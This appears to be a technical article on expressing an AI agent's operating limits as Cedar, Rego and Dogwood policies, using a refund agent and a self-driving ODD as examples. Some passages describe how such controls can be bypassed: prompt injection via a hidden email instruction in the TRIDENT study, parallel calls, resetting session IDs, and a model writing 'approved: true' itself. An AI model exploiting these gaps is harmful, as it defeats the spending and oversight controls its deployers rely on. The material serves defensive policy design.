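For Cedar, suppose that the vehicle requests permission to drive at a given speed, in whole kilometres per hour:

```cedar
permit(principal, action == Action::"drive", resource)
when { context.speed_kmh <= 80 };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"drive", resource)
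when { context.fog == "heavy" && context.speed_kmh > 40 };
```

The forbid policy matches the only case that violates the implication, heavy fog with a speed above 40 km/h. An author could instead write one permit with the condition `context.speed_kmh <= (if context.fog == "heavy" then 40 else 80)`. That is shorter, but a second permit could then allow 60 km/h in heavy fog.

In Rego, the author can calculate the limit first:

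```rego
package vehicle

default inside := false

limit := 40 if input.fog == "heavy"
limit := 80 if input.fog != "heavy"

inside if input.speed_kmh <= limit
```

The three versions agree whenever both values are present:

| Heavy fog | Speed (km/h) | v ≤ 80 | Heavy fog ⇒ v ≤ 40 | Result | Cedar policies that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 30 | True | True | Inside | Permit |
| No | 60 | True | True | Inside | Permit |
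| No | 90 | False | True | Outside | None |
| Yes | 30 | True | True | Inside | Permit |
| Yes | 60 | True | False | Outside | Permit and forbid |
| Yes | 90 | False | False | Outside | Forbid |

The implication is true in every row without heavy fog, because it restricts nothing there.

ASAM's version in the second trial syntax doesn't express the rule. It uses a term, `speed_safe`, that the example never defines, and its last line excludes low speeds in heavy fog, which the rule should allow.

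### Constructs that need rebuilding

Comparisons and lists translate almost word for word. Inheritance down a taxonomy takes more work. An ODD that excludes junctions, for example, also excludes roundabouts. Cedar's nearest equivalent is the operator `in`, which follows an entity's chain of parents. The shop could declare product categories as entities, place phones under electronics, and forbid refunds on anything in `Category::"electronics"`.

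In Cedar, however, the application supplies this chain as data. If it fails to send the entry for phones, `in` returns false, according to Cedar's documentation. The forbid policy then no longer covers phones, and the engine reports no error. In Rego, the policy author has to store the tree in `data` and compute the ancestors.

The languages also differ in arithmetic. ASAM's list includes division and remainders, while Cedar can add, subtract and multiply whole numbers but not divide them. Cedar's 2024 design did not let a policy multiply two attributes, such as a price and a quantity, but its current documentation does. ASAM's rule that the speed must stay below 95 per cent of the local limit has to be rewritten for Cedar, which cannot multiply by 0.95. Multiplying both sides by 100 gives `100 * context.speed < 95 * context.speed_limit`. Rego accepts the original form.

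The same rule needs an outside function to find the local limit. ASAM's concept lets the ODD name a function in a C or Python library. Rego authors can define functions in Rego itself, and an organisation can add its own built-in functions to Open Policy Agent. Cedar cannot call outside code, so the application has to look up the limit and put it in the context. This keeps the policy simple enough to analyse, but a reviewer must read the application's code to see where `speed_limit` comes from.

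### What happens when no rule applies

In ASAM's concept, an ODD must have a mode and a reference to a taxonomy, and everything else is optional. An ODD includes everything in the taxonomy that it doesn't mention if its mode is permissive, and excludes it if the mode is restrictive. An ODD with only the two required elements therefore covers the whole taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode.

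ASAM recommends restrictive mode and illustrates the reason with a taxonomy that grows. The taxonomy lists low, medium and heavy rainfall and thunderstorms, and somebody later adds cloudbursts. Every permissive ODD that uses the taxonomy and doesn't mention cloudbursts now includes them, although nobody has edited those ODDs or tested the vehicles in cloudbursts. The shop would have the same problem if it added Portuguese to its list of languages to handle product questions. A permissive ODD for refunds that ruled out only Spanish would then include refunds in Portuguese.

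Read literally, an ODD in restrictive mode can exclude every situation. If it mentions motorways but not weather, every kind of weather is outside the ODD, and since every situation has some weather, no situation is inside. In Shakeri's terms, one of the sets in the product is empty, so the whole product is empty. ASAM's first trial syntax avoids this by setting each unmentioned attribute to a default value, such as no rain. Somebody still has to choose those defaults, which become part of the ODD's boundary.

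Cedar always denies a request that no permit matches. This resembles restrictive mode, but it applies to whole requests, not single attributes. A permit with no condition on the language attribute, for example, allows every language. This matches what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, under which a specification that doesn't mention road types covers all of them. If a developer translated a restrictive ODD into a Cedar permit by copying only the attributes it mentions, the permit would therefore allow more than the ODD does. The permit needs a condition for every attribute that matters, including those the ODD excludes by not mentioning them.

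In Rego, the policy writer chooses the default. `default allow := false` gives default deny, and `default allow := true` followed by a list of denials gives a permissive policy. Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends setting a default for access control so that the calling program always gets true or false.

### Exceptions and conflicts

In the first trial syntax, every `keep` line must hold, so a restriction always overrides an inclusion. The second trial syntax attaches exceptions to individual statements with `EXCEPT WHEN`. ASAM makes authors who mix several inclusions and exclusions responsible for avoiding accidental changes to the ODD's scope.

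In Cedar, a forbid policy overrides any permit. According to Cedar's documentation, this lets people understand a forbid policy without reading any permits, including ones that somebody adds later. It also means that people can make an exception to a forbid only by editing it. If the shop forbids refunds above 500 dollars and wants to exempt supervisors, a new permit for supervisors has no effect. Someone has to add `unless { principal in Team::"supervisors" }` to the forbid policy. This seems a good design for an agent's hard limits, because it forces the person granting the exception to look at the limit.

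Rego has no fixed precedence, but an author can put rules in order with `else`:

```rego
decision := "allow" if {
  input.role == "supervisor"
} else := "deny" if {
  input.args.amount > 500
}
```

OPA stops at the first branch that matches, so a supervisor can refund 650 dollars. If the branches were in the opposite order, OPA would deny the same request. Open Policy Agent advises authors to use `else` sparingly because it ties rules tightly together.

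### Missing values and errors

Shakeri assumes that every attribute has a value at every time and place, but acknowledges that a vehicle may have no smoke detector. The permissive assumption handles attributes that the specification doesn't mention, but it doesn't help when a rule depends on fog and the fog sensor has failed.

One solution is to make "unknown" a value. In the six-situation example, pedestrians would be present, absent or unknown, which gives nine situations. The statement "pedestrians = absent" then excludes the three situations where pedestrians are "unknown", without any further rule. The shop's language detector could likewise return "unknown" for a message with only an order number and a photograph. The author of the rules then has to decide whether that value falls inside or outside the operating domain.

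Cedar skips a policy that reads an absent attribute, so a missing value can disable the shop's currency rule. Suppose the refund tool treats the currency as optional, and the agent, working for John, requests a refund of 120 with no currency. The permit policy is true because it checks only the amount and the username. Evaluating `context.input.currency == "USD"` in the forbid policy causes an error, so Cedar skips that policy. Cedar then returns Allow because one permit policy is true and no forbid policy is.

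The operator `has` tests whether an attribute exists, and it provides the guard:

```cedar
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has currency &&
  context.input.currency == "USD"
};
```

If the currency is missing, `has` returns false. Cedar doesn't evaluate the right-hand side of `&&` when the left-hand side is false, so no error occurs. The exemption fails, so the forbid policy applies and the engine denies the refund.

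The same test in a `when` clause has the opposite effect. A design proposal for Cedar discusses a forbid policy whose `when` clause begins `resource has owner`, and notes that the policy does nothing to a resource without an owner. That is harmless if the policy was meant only for files that have owners. For the currency it would reopen the hole:

| Condition in the forbid policy | USD | EUR | No currency |
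|---|---|---|---|
| `unless { currency == "USD" }` | Allow | Deny | Allow, with an error |
| `unless { has currency && currency == "USD" }` | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| `when { has currency && currency != "USD" }` | Allow | Deny | Allow, with no error |

The table shortens the attribute names. The condition in the last row is the most dangerous because it looks carefully written. Cedar's validator can catch the unguarded policy, but it accepts both guarded ones.

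Validation also depends on requests matching the schema, which the engine doesn't check by default. In an example from Cedar's documentation, a policy that passed validation fails on an employee record that has `firstName` where the schema requires `name`. Cedar provides functions that check each request against the schema, but the application has to call them, and they don't confirm that every entity in a request exists.

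Integer overflow is another error that validation misses. Suppose the shop converts dollars to cents inside a forbid policy, with `context.input.amount * 100 > 50000`. For a refund of 10¹⁷ dollars, the product exceeds Cedar's largest whole number, about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, so the engine skips the policy. The policy would stop a refund of 501 dollars but not this one, although a permit with its own limit would still block it. Comparing the amount directly with 500 avoids the multiplication.

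Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error, but rejected the idea because an application with 100 working policies might start denying everything when somebody added a faulty 101st. That concern is reasonable for a website with many users, but for an agent that pays out money, a stoppage probably costs less than a wrong payment. The engine's response lists any errors, so a shop that runs its own engine can refuse every Allow that comes with one. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, which documents a ready-made Cedar check for agents' tool calls, describes the check's design as fail-closed. A deployer should still test it with a missing argument, since Cedar can return an ordinary Allow when an error makes it skip a forbid policy.

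Rego produces no error for a missing field. The expression is undefined, so the rule that contains it doesn't hold. This is safe in a rule that allows something, provided that the default is to deny. In a rule that denies something, a small difference in wording matters:

```rego
# no denial if the currency is missing
deny if input.args.currency != "USD"

# denial if the currency is missing
deny if not input.args.currency == "USD"
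```

The `!=` comparison is undefined when the currency is absent, but `not` turns an undefined expression into true, so the second rule works as a guard. Similarly, if the fog reading is missing, neither `limit` rule holds and the vehicle is outside its ODD. Shortening the code to `default limit := 80` would keep the same results for complete inputs, but would permit 80 km/h if the fog sensor failed.

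When a built-in Rego function fails, for example when decoding a malformed login token, its result is also undefined by default. In most versions of the engine, an operator can switch on a strict mode that makes such errors stop the evaluation. Giving a function a default value doesn't always prevent an undefined result, because a call with an undefined argument stays undefined.

### Union, intersection and difference

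A specification selects a set, so authors can combine two specifications, A and B, with ordinary set operations. The OpenODD column uses the second trial syntax, which names the result with `TAG`.

| | OpenODD concept | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A or B | `SUITABLE * WHEN A OR B TAG C` | Keep both permits | `c if a` and `c if b` |
| In both | `SUITABLE * WHEN A AND B TAG C` | One permit with both conditions | `c if { a; b }` |
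| In A but not B | `SUITABLE * WHEN A AND NOT(B) TAG C` | Permit A and forbid B | `c if { a; not b }` |

The Cedar column describes single permits. Whole policy sets are harder to combine because they may contain forbids. If P₁ and P₂ are the requests that match the permits in two sets, and F₁ and F₂ are those that match the forbids, then putting all the policies together allows

(P₁ ∪ P₂) \ (F₁ ∪ F₂),

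while the true union is

(P₁ \ F₁) ∪ (P₂ \ F₂).

The merged set never allows more than the union and often allows less. Suppose the shop opens a German branch with a permit for refunds in euros. If it merges that permit with the American policies, the forbid on currencies other than dollars blocks every German refund. A developer can get the exact union by evaluating the two sets separately and accepting an Allow from either one. Requiring an Allow from both gives the intersection.

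Separate evaluation also suits an agent that has both an ODD and a permission policy. The agent should act only on requests that satisfy both. Checking each one separately lets the gateway identify which one a request fails and send the case to the right person.

The set difference operation shows which required conditions a system cannot yet handle. In ASAM's example, a city's requirements include fog, snow, dense traffic and cyclists. The vehicle's ODD includes none of these, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there. The city's requirements also list speeds up to 60 km/h, while the vehicle's ODD stops at 50 km/h. A program that subtracted the vehicle's ODD from the city's requirements would report speeds between 50 and 60 km/h as another gap. ASAM explains that this is not a gap, because the city's figure is the speed of other traffic and the vehicle's figure is its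 own top speed. Both specifications call the attribute `speed`, and no operator can detect that the meanings differ.

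## Limiting sequences, rates and running totals

The rules still don't include the refund agent's daily limit. The shop allows at most 2,000 dollars of refunds in 24 hours, so whether the agent may refund 450 dollars at four in the afternoon depends on how much it refunded earlier.

### Why one request is not enough

Suppose the agent, working for John, requests five refunds of 450 dollars on five orders. The requests differ only in the order number, so a Cedar rule about the amount that allows the first also allows the fifth. A stateless engine decides from the current request alone, but a daily limit also depends on earlier requests. So do rules such as "get approval first" and "at most three refunds an hour". The shop could require an argument such as `approved: true`, but the model fills in the arguments and could write "true" without approval.

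Rules about the time of day don't need a history, because the gateway supplies the current time with each request. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that a rule allowing refunds only during business hours can therefore be written in plain Cedar.

Like a Cedar policy, an ODD doesn't describe behaviour over time. It leaves that to scenario languages such as OpenSCENARIO, which don't specify what a gateway should permit. An ODD's author could declare "dollars refunded in the last 24 hours" as an attribute, but another component would have to keep the total, and the ODD wouldn't specify how.

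### Dogwood's operators

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood likewise denies by default and gives forbids precedence over permits. The new conditions go in a block marked `temporal`. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's temporal operators are based on a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means the logic can set time limits, and "first-order" means it has variables for values such as amounts.

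AWS's *Temporal policies* illustrates the language with an agent that sells shares. A rule permits a sale only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the previous hour for the same stock and number of shares. The rule requires fields of the earlier event to equal fields of the current request, so an approval to sell 100 shares of one company doesn't permit a sale of 200, or of another company's shares.

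AgentCore's temporal policies offer four main operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly within w` | A matching event occurred in the last w |
| `a since within w b` | Event b occurred in the last w, and a has held ever since |
| `count` | The number of matching events |
| `sum` | The total of one field over the matching events |

Let n be the current event and τ(i) the time of event i. Under the usual semantics of this logic, `a since within w b` is true at n if there is an event i ≤ n such that τ(n) − τ(i) ≤ w, b is true at i, and a is true at every event after i, up to and including n.

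The shop can use this matching to catch a refund in yen that the agent has labelled as dollars. If the shop has a tool that looks up orders, it can forbid any refund whose currency differs from the one the tool returned:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Orders__look_up"::response{
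    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    output.currency: context.input.currency
  }
};
```

Here `input` and `output` refer to the earlier lookup, and `context.input` refers to the refund. The model still writes the refund's currency, but it must match the value from the order database.

The refund rule requires a `response` event from the lookup tool. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore records a request event when it authorises a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. The shop therefore also needs a permit for the lookup tool, since a denied lookup never produces a response.

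Under AWS's share-sale rule, an agent with approval to sell 100 shares could sell 100 shares several times, because `formerly` remains true for the whole hour. AWS's pattern for a one-use approval prevents this by using `since` to permit the action only if no such action has completed since the last approval. This works when the agent waits for each call to finish. If it sends two sales at once, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so one approval could still cover both.

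### Five refunds of 450 dollars

The daily limit adds up the amounts of the refund requests:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum usd for (usd: Long), (p: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund"::request{
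          input.amount: usd, eventResource: resource
        } && tp(p)))) == spent
    && spent > 2000
};
```

The variable `p` gives each refund its own point in time. Without it, four refunds of 450 would presumably count as a single value of 450 that occurred at some time during the day.

In AgentCore, a condition on request events includes the request that the engine is deciding. A condition on response events can't include it, because the refund hasn't happened yet. Replacing `request` with `response` therefore changes the fifth decision:

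| Refund | Earlier total | Total with this refund | Rule on requests | Rule on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 450 | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | 450 | 900 | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | 900 | 1,350 | Allow | Allow |
| 4 | 1,350 | 1,800 | Allow | Allow |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,250 | Deny | Allow |

With the rule on responses, the engine compares 1,800 with 2,000 and allows the fifth refund. If the agent makes one refund at a time, the total can exceed 2,000 by at most one refund, so with a limit of 500 dollars per order it can't go above 2,500.

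Parallel calls remove that ceiling. InfoQ repeats an AWS example in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive before any has settled. With a cap of 5,000 dollars, a policy that sums responses allows all three, while one that sums requests denies the third. Ten simultaneous refunds of 450 dollars would get past the shop's limit in the same way. A spending cap should therefore sum the amounts in requests.

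Counting requests can overstate the amount refunded, because a refund that the engine authorises but the payment service rejects still adds to the total. If a 450-dollar refund fails twice and then succeeds, the total rises by 1,350 dollars. Overcounting is safer than undercounting, but it may stop legitimate refunds on a day when the payment service is unreliable.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether denied requests count toward a running total. The authoring guide classifies them as errors, which a sum over requests leaves out. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts every attempt as a request, including denied ones. Suppose the engine has denied the fifth refund and another customer is owed 100 dollars. Under the guide's definition, the total is 1,800 + 100 = 1,900, and the refund goes through. If the denied 450 dollars also counts,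 the total is 1,800 + 450 + 100 = 2,350, and the agent's failed attempt blocks a refund that was within the limit. The guide is probably the better authority, but the shop can check by sending these requests through a test gateway.

AWS's example of a cumulative budget uses `>=`, which would deny the last of four 500-dollar refunds even though they add up to exactly the 2,000-dollar limit. A refund of minus 1,000 dollars would lower the total and allow more spending, so the shop needs a separate rule that amounts must be positive.

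History rules are easy to get wrong, even for AWS, which sells the service. Its *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) presents seven rules for a private-banking agent, including a cap of 60,000 dollars on trades. As printed, the cap adds up a `cost` field from price lookups, not from trades. It is also one of several permits for the same trading tool, and one matching permit is enough to allow a trade. Another permit allows any trade below 25,000 dollars, so the agent could exceed the cap with a series of smaller trades. Writing the cap as a `forbid`, as in the shop's rule, avoids this second problem.

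### One total per session, agent or customer

The shop's limit applies to the agent, but a rule could instead keep a separate total for each conversation or each customer. Suppose Ana receives two of the five refunds in a morning conversation and one in an afternoon conversation, and Ben receives the other two in a single conversation.

| Separate total for each | Largest total, in dollars | Result for the fifth refund |
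|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 900 | Allow |
| Customer | 1,350 | Allow |
| Agent | 2,250 | Deny |

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, which it identifies by a session ID and the caller's authenticated identity. The application chooses the ID and sends it with each request. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation in most cases, and a stable ID per user for daily budgets. With a new ID for each conversation, the shop's 2,000-dollar limit would apply to each conversation separately, so an agent with fifty conversations a day could refund 100,000 dollars a day.

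A stable ID works as long as the agent acts only for John. If it also acts for a colleague, Mary, AgentCore keeps a separate history for her, and the agent can refund 2,000 dollars for each of them. AWS acknowledges that rewording a rule cannot make a cap span several sessions. The shop could run all refunds under one service account, but its policies could then not distinguish John from Mary. Broad sessions may also be slow, because each processes only one authorisation request at a time.

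For a limit per customer, the rule would also have to match the customer number in earlier requests with the one in the current request. The refund tool would need to take the customer number as an argument, and the limit would still cover only one session.

Whoever chooses the session ID can reset the total by choosing a new one, so AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. The application should therefore set the ID in code that the model can't influence.

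### Limits of the service and the open interpreter

According to its documentation, AgentCore allows at most 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and a window of 24 hours. The shop's daily limit just fits in that window, but a weekly or monthly budget would not.

When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the engine's active temporal sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. If an agent with a daily cap of 2,000 dollars has refunded 1,800 by noon and an administrator then corrects some other temporal rule, the agent can refund another 2,000 that afternoon. AWS says it does this because the recorded history no longer matches the current rules. That is understandable, but a shop with a daily cap should make such changes when they do least harm, or subtract the refunds already made from that day's cap.

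AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes separate rate limits in AgentCore's gateway, which cap each user's requests, model tokens and connection time in windows of a second or a minute. These limits will stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but not one that makes a 450-dollar refund every two hours. To limit refunds to three an hour, the shop needs a Dogwood rule that denies a refund when the `count` exceeds three. The count includes the current request, so the engine denies the fourth refund.

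Outside AgentCore, Dogwood isn't ready for production use. AWS published the language under the Apache 2.0 licence with a reference interpreter, but intends the interpreter only for exploring and testing. An organisation that wanted to run its own version would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. It would also have to decide how long to keep records that may contain personal data. Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

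AWS plans to add windows tied to the calendar and rules about what must eventually happen, such as "notify the customer after every refund". Rules of the second kind are harder to enforce, because a gateway that only allows or denies calls can stop a refund but can't make the agent send a message. They seem to need an enforcer that can cause actions as well as suppress them, the kind Hublet, Basin and Krstić study in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*.

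### TRIDENT's automaton policies

*Trident* (2026) describes a security system that tracks an agent's history with a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by permitted steps. The current state records how far the agent has got. Each step names a tool and a condition on the call's arguments, and registers save values for later comparison. A policy for the refund agent could start in a state where the agent may only look up an order. The lookup would save the order number and move the automaton to a second state, where the agent may refund only that order.

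In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The policy saves the name of the person who forwarded the email and allows replies only to that person. The payment rule is a template with a blank for the account number, which the system fills in from the company's vendor records after the agent looks up the caterer. The rule permits one successful payment of at most 5,000 dollars. If the email contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, the policy blocks the payment because that account number doesn't come from the vendor records.

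TRIDENT can restrict the order and number of calls and compare a call with earlier values, but the paper doesn't list sums among these abilities. The shop could instead allow at most four refunds of up to 500 dollars each, which would keep the total within 2,000 dollars. But a fifth refund would then fail even if all five were for 20 dollars. TRIDENT's policies also follow a single task, so a daily total across many conversations would need a separate mechanism. However, its checker can prove that every sequence of calls allowed by one policy is also allowed by another, which Dogwood's users can't do with Cedar's tools.

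The researchers tested TRIDENT with four models on ReplanInject, their own benchmark of 45 tasks. Nearly all of the tasks require the agent to base part of its plan on text that an attacker may have altered. They ran the same tests on Progent, the system in which a language model rewrites the permissions during a task.

| Result on attacked runs, across four models | TRIDENT | Progent |
|---|---|---|
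| Tasks completed | 54 to 74% | 34 to 69% |
| Successful attacks, every approval granted | 3.4 to 4.8% | 7.0 to 41.8% |
| Successful attacks, careful reviewer | 0% | 5.8 to 11.9% |

TRIDENT needed approval about once per run and, with GPT-4.1, cost 3.8 times as much as Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES, a defence that labels data by how much the agent can trust it, completed 75 per cent of tasks, compared with 64 per cent for TRIDENT, but needed more approvals. The researchers did not test the newest models because those already resist many of the attacks.

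These results are good evidence for the whole design but weaker evidence for automaton policies, because TRIDENT also divides the agent among three language models, and the one that plans never reads untrusted text. In more than 93 per cent of the attacked runs on ReplanInject, the planner didn't propose the attacker's call, so the policy had nothing to block.

### Passing the history to a stateless engine

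A shop that runs its own policy engine can keep the total in a database and send it with each request. The engine remains stateless, and the rule is ordinary Cedar:

```cedar
forbid(principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless {
  context has refunded_24h &&
  context.amount <= 2000 - context.refunded_24h
};
```

For the fifth refund, the database supplies a total of 1,800, and the engine denies the request because 450 is more than the remaining 200. If the total is missing, the `has` test fails and the forbid applies. Dogwood works in much the same way internally. Its interpreter turns each temporal condition into a Cedar context field and fills it from the event history before Cedar evaluates the request. In Rego, the application could send the list of earlier refunds, and the policy could add them up.

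This approach has fewer restrictions than AgentCore's sessions. The database can keep totals per agent, per customer or per month, and editing a policy doesn't erase them. Cedar's analysis tools still work, but they can only treat `refunded_24h` as an arbitrary number, so they can't detect that the query behind it leaves out yesterday evening's refunds.

The application also has to prevent two simultaneous requests from reading the same total. If both read 1,400, the engine allows two refunds of 450, which bring the total to 2,300 dollars. Applications usually prevent this by reserving the amount in the database before querying the engine, and releasing it if the engine denies the request or the payment fails. `refunded_24h` must then exclude the current refund, or the rule would count it twice.

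This is probably the better choice for a daily cap if a shop has its own engine and a reliable database. It doesn't work directly on AgentCore, where Cedar's context contains the arguments of the tool call, so the model itself would have to report how much it had already spent. Dogwood is more convenient for rules about sequences, such as a lookup before a refund, because the application doesn't need a new field for every rule.

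### What a history limit has to declare

"At most 2,000 dollars a day" leaves out most of what an engine needs. An envelope format should require four declarations for any limit that depends on history:

| Declaration | What the author must decide | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Which calls count, whether the current one does, and which field to add up | Amounts of all authorised refunds, including the current request |
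| Window | How far back to look | 24 hours |
| Scope of the count | Whose calls share one total | All of the agent's refunds, for any employee or customer |
| Reset | When earlier events stop counting | Each refund drops out after 24 hours, and nothing else clears the total |

The window and the reset are separate decisions. If the total restarted at midnight, the agent could refund $1,800 at 11 p.m. and another $1,800 at 12:30 a.m. The shop's rolling 24-hour window prevents this, but only if the total also persists across new conversations and edits to the rules. AgentCore can enforce the event and the window in this table. It enforces the scope only if all refunds run under one identity and one session ID, and it can't guarantee the reset condition, because changing a temporal policy clears the history.

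## Checking a specification for errors and comparing two specifications

An operating envelope with declared attributes, combined conditions and limits on history has many places for a small mistake. ASAM's concept paper lists people who would want software to find such mistakes. A test engineer wants to know whether an ODD is "well-formed and non-contradictory", and a data scientist wants to know which scenarios a new version adds or removes. Their requests involve four different checks:

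1. **Well-formedness.** Software can read the file, and the rules use declared attributes with the right types.
2. **Consistency.** The rules leave at least one situation allowed.
3. **Membership.** A given situation is allowed.
4. **Containment.** Everything that one specification allows, another allows too.

A parser and a type checker can check that a specification is well formed. An SMT solver can do the remaining checks. It receives a formula with unknowns, such as an amount and a currency, and searches for values that make the formula true. The solver first treats each comparison as either true or false and picks a combination that would make the whole formula true. Special procedures for numbers and text then test whether that combination is possible. For example, an amount can't be both below 100 and above 500, so the solver rules that combination out and tries another. If it finds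 suitable values, it returns "satisfiable" along with the values. If it rules out every combination, it returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such values exist.

Let S(x) mean that specification S allows situation x. The three checks then need these formulas:

| Check | Formula | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of S | S(x) | Something is allowed | The rules exclude everything |
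| Membership of situation c in S | S(x) ∧ x = c | c is inside | c is outside |
| Containment of A in B | A(x) ∧ ¬B(x) | A allows something that B refuses | A is contained in B |

In a consistency check, "unsatisfiable" means that the specification contradicts itself, while in a containment check it means that one specification is contained in the other. Anyone who automates both checks therefore has to interpret their results separately. The consistency check should come first, because a contradictory specification allows nothing, so every situation appears to be outside it and it is contained in every other specification.

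### The parking assistant in VeriODD

Rafie and colleagues built VeriODD to translate ODDs from YAML into solver formulas. Aniculaesei and colleagues had demonstrated the method in 2023, but somebody had to write the formulas by hand. With shortened names, the rules for the parking assistant are:

```yaml
supported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    length: > 12 m
    is_curve: true
unsupported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface: [puddle, snow_covered]
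    location: [on_shoulder, partly_on_lane]
parking:
  INCLUDE_AND: [supported]
  EXCLUDE_OR: [unsupported]
```

An ordinary YAML parser would reject the line about length, because `>` at the start of a value introduces a block of text. VeriODD accepts the line because it has its own grammar. A team that passes such files between tools should therefore quote the value, if its tools allow that.

VeriODD turns each module into a logical function. Together they form this condition:

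(length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (on shoulder ∨ partly on lane))

The current situation is a parking lot 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. VeriODD adds these four facts to the formula and runs the solver Z3. The length and the curve satisfy the supported module. The snow and the shoulder satisfy the unsupported module, so its negation is false, which makes the whole condition false. The facts leave no other values to try, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that the situation is outside the ODD.

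A user can also choose which modules to check. Checking the supported module alone gives "satisfiable" for the same situation, so the user can infer that the exclusion caused the failure. To check consistency, the user runs the ODD without a situation. This detects a contradiction only if the ODD excludes every situation. An ODD that accidentally excludes every wet surface would pass because dry surfaces remain. Its author could catch the error by adding a situation that should be inside, such as a puddle away from the shoulder and the lane.

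Missing values need care. Suppose that the surface sensor fails and the description of the situation leaves out the surface. The solver can then choose a value freely. It picks something other than a puddle or snow and answers "satisfiable", although the car may be standing in snow. The answer means only that the situation could be inside the ODD. To establish that it is inside, a monitor must run a further check for the same facts combined with the negation of the ODD:

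facts(x) ∧ ¬ODD(x)

If this formula is unsatisfiable, no possible surface puts the situation outside the operating domain. If both formulas are satisfiable, the answer depends on the missing value, and the monitor should treat the situation as unknown. The published example avoids this problem because it gives all four values.

Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests that compare the output of VeriODD's translators with the expected text. These tests catch accidental changes but don't show that the expected text means the same as the YAML. The team also tried the tool on confidential material from a carmaker and reports that it worked as intended.

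In a speed test, VeriODD checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against an ODD with 6 variables and another with 1,000. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, as expected, because VeriODD starts a fresh solver for each one. This is encouraging for someone checking a large set of recorded drives, but the test gives less information about how the time grows when the rules become more complicated.

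The translation has several weak points. Besides dropping the unit, it declares the length as a whole number, which leaves no way to represent a lot of 12.5 metres. The printed formula for the top-level module has misplaced brackets. In shortened form, it contains

```
(and supported) (not unsupported)
```

where it should have

```
(and supported (not unsupported))
```

A solver would report a syntax error for the printed version instead of "unsatisfiable". The version in ordinary logical notation is correct, so this is probably a typo in the paper. Full alignment with the YAML format of OpenODD 1.0.0 and a public programming interface were left for future work. VeriODD doesn't offer a containment check, although a developer could build one from the functions it generates.

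### A refund of exactly 500 dollars

Containment checks are better developed for Cedar. In June 2025, AWS released Cedar Analysis, an open-source tool that compares two sets of policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible results: the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each set allows something the other refuses.

A good test is the mismatch in AWS's documentation between the requirement, "$500 or less", and the policy, which tests for less than 500. To compare them, somebody first has to write the requirement as a policy too, with `context.input.amount <= 500` and the same condition about John. With a for the amount, two formulas settle the comparison:

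| What the check looks for | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A refund that the policy allows and the requirement refuses | a < 500 ∧ ¬(a ≤ 500) | Unsatisfiable |
| A refund that the requirement allows and the policy refuses | a ≤ 500 ∧ ¬(a < 500) | Satisfiable, with a = 500 |

In the second formula, ¬(a < 500) means that a is at least 500. Since a is also at most 500, it must be exactly 500, and any correct solver has to return that value. Cedar Analysis would classify AWS's policy as less permissive than the requirement. A tester who tried refunds of 120 and 650 dollars would find no difference.

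A security reviewer who runs only the check in the first row might approve the policy, since it never pays out too much. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that a program that denies everything passes such one-way checks but is useless. It treats whether the program allows what it is supposed to allow as a separate question.

A team should run the comparison in both directions. Vatsa and colleagues do the equivalent when they check generated policies against both a minimum and a maximum.

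The solver works only from the two formulas. If the same person mistakenly writes `< 500` in both the policy and the formal requirement, the two are equivalent and the solver does not detect the mistake. Having somebody else write the requirement from the original sentence makes this less likely.

The same check shows where ASAM's two versions of the heavy-rain rule disagree. The first allows speeds from 0 to 60 km/h, and the second allows any speed below 60. The solver returns 60 as a speed that only the first version allows, and a negative speed as one that only the second allows, because the second has no lower limit. Declaring a range for speed that excludes negative values would remove this useless example. For refunds, however, a negative example would be useful because it would reveal a missing lower limit.

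### Other mistakes that Cedar's tools find

Cedar's validator checks whether a policy is well-formed. It runs a separate check for each combination of principal type, action and resource type. According to Cutler and colleagues, this takes longer than one general check but avoids many false alarms, because an attribute may exist for one type of resource and not for another. The validator works only with types, though, and can't in general compare what two policies allow.

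Cedar Analysis goes further because it gives the solver the full conditions. AWS illustrates its findings with rules for a shop's agent:

| Finding | Example |
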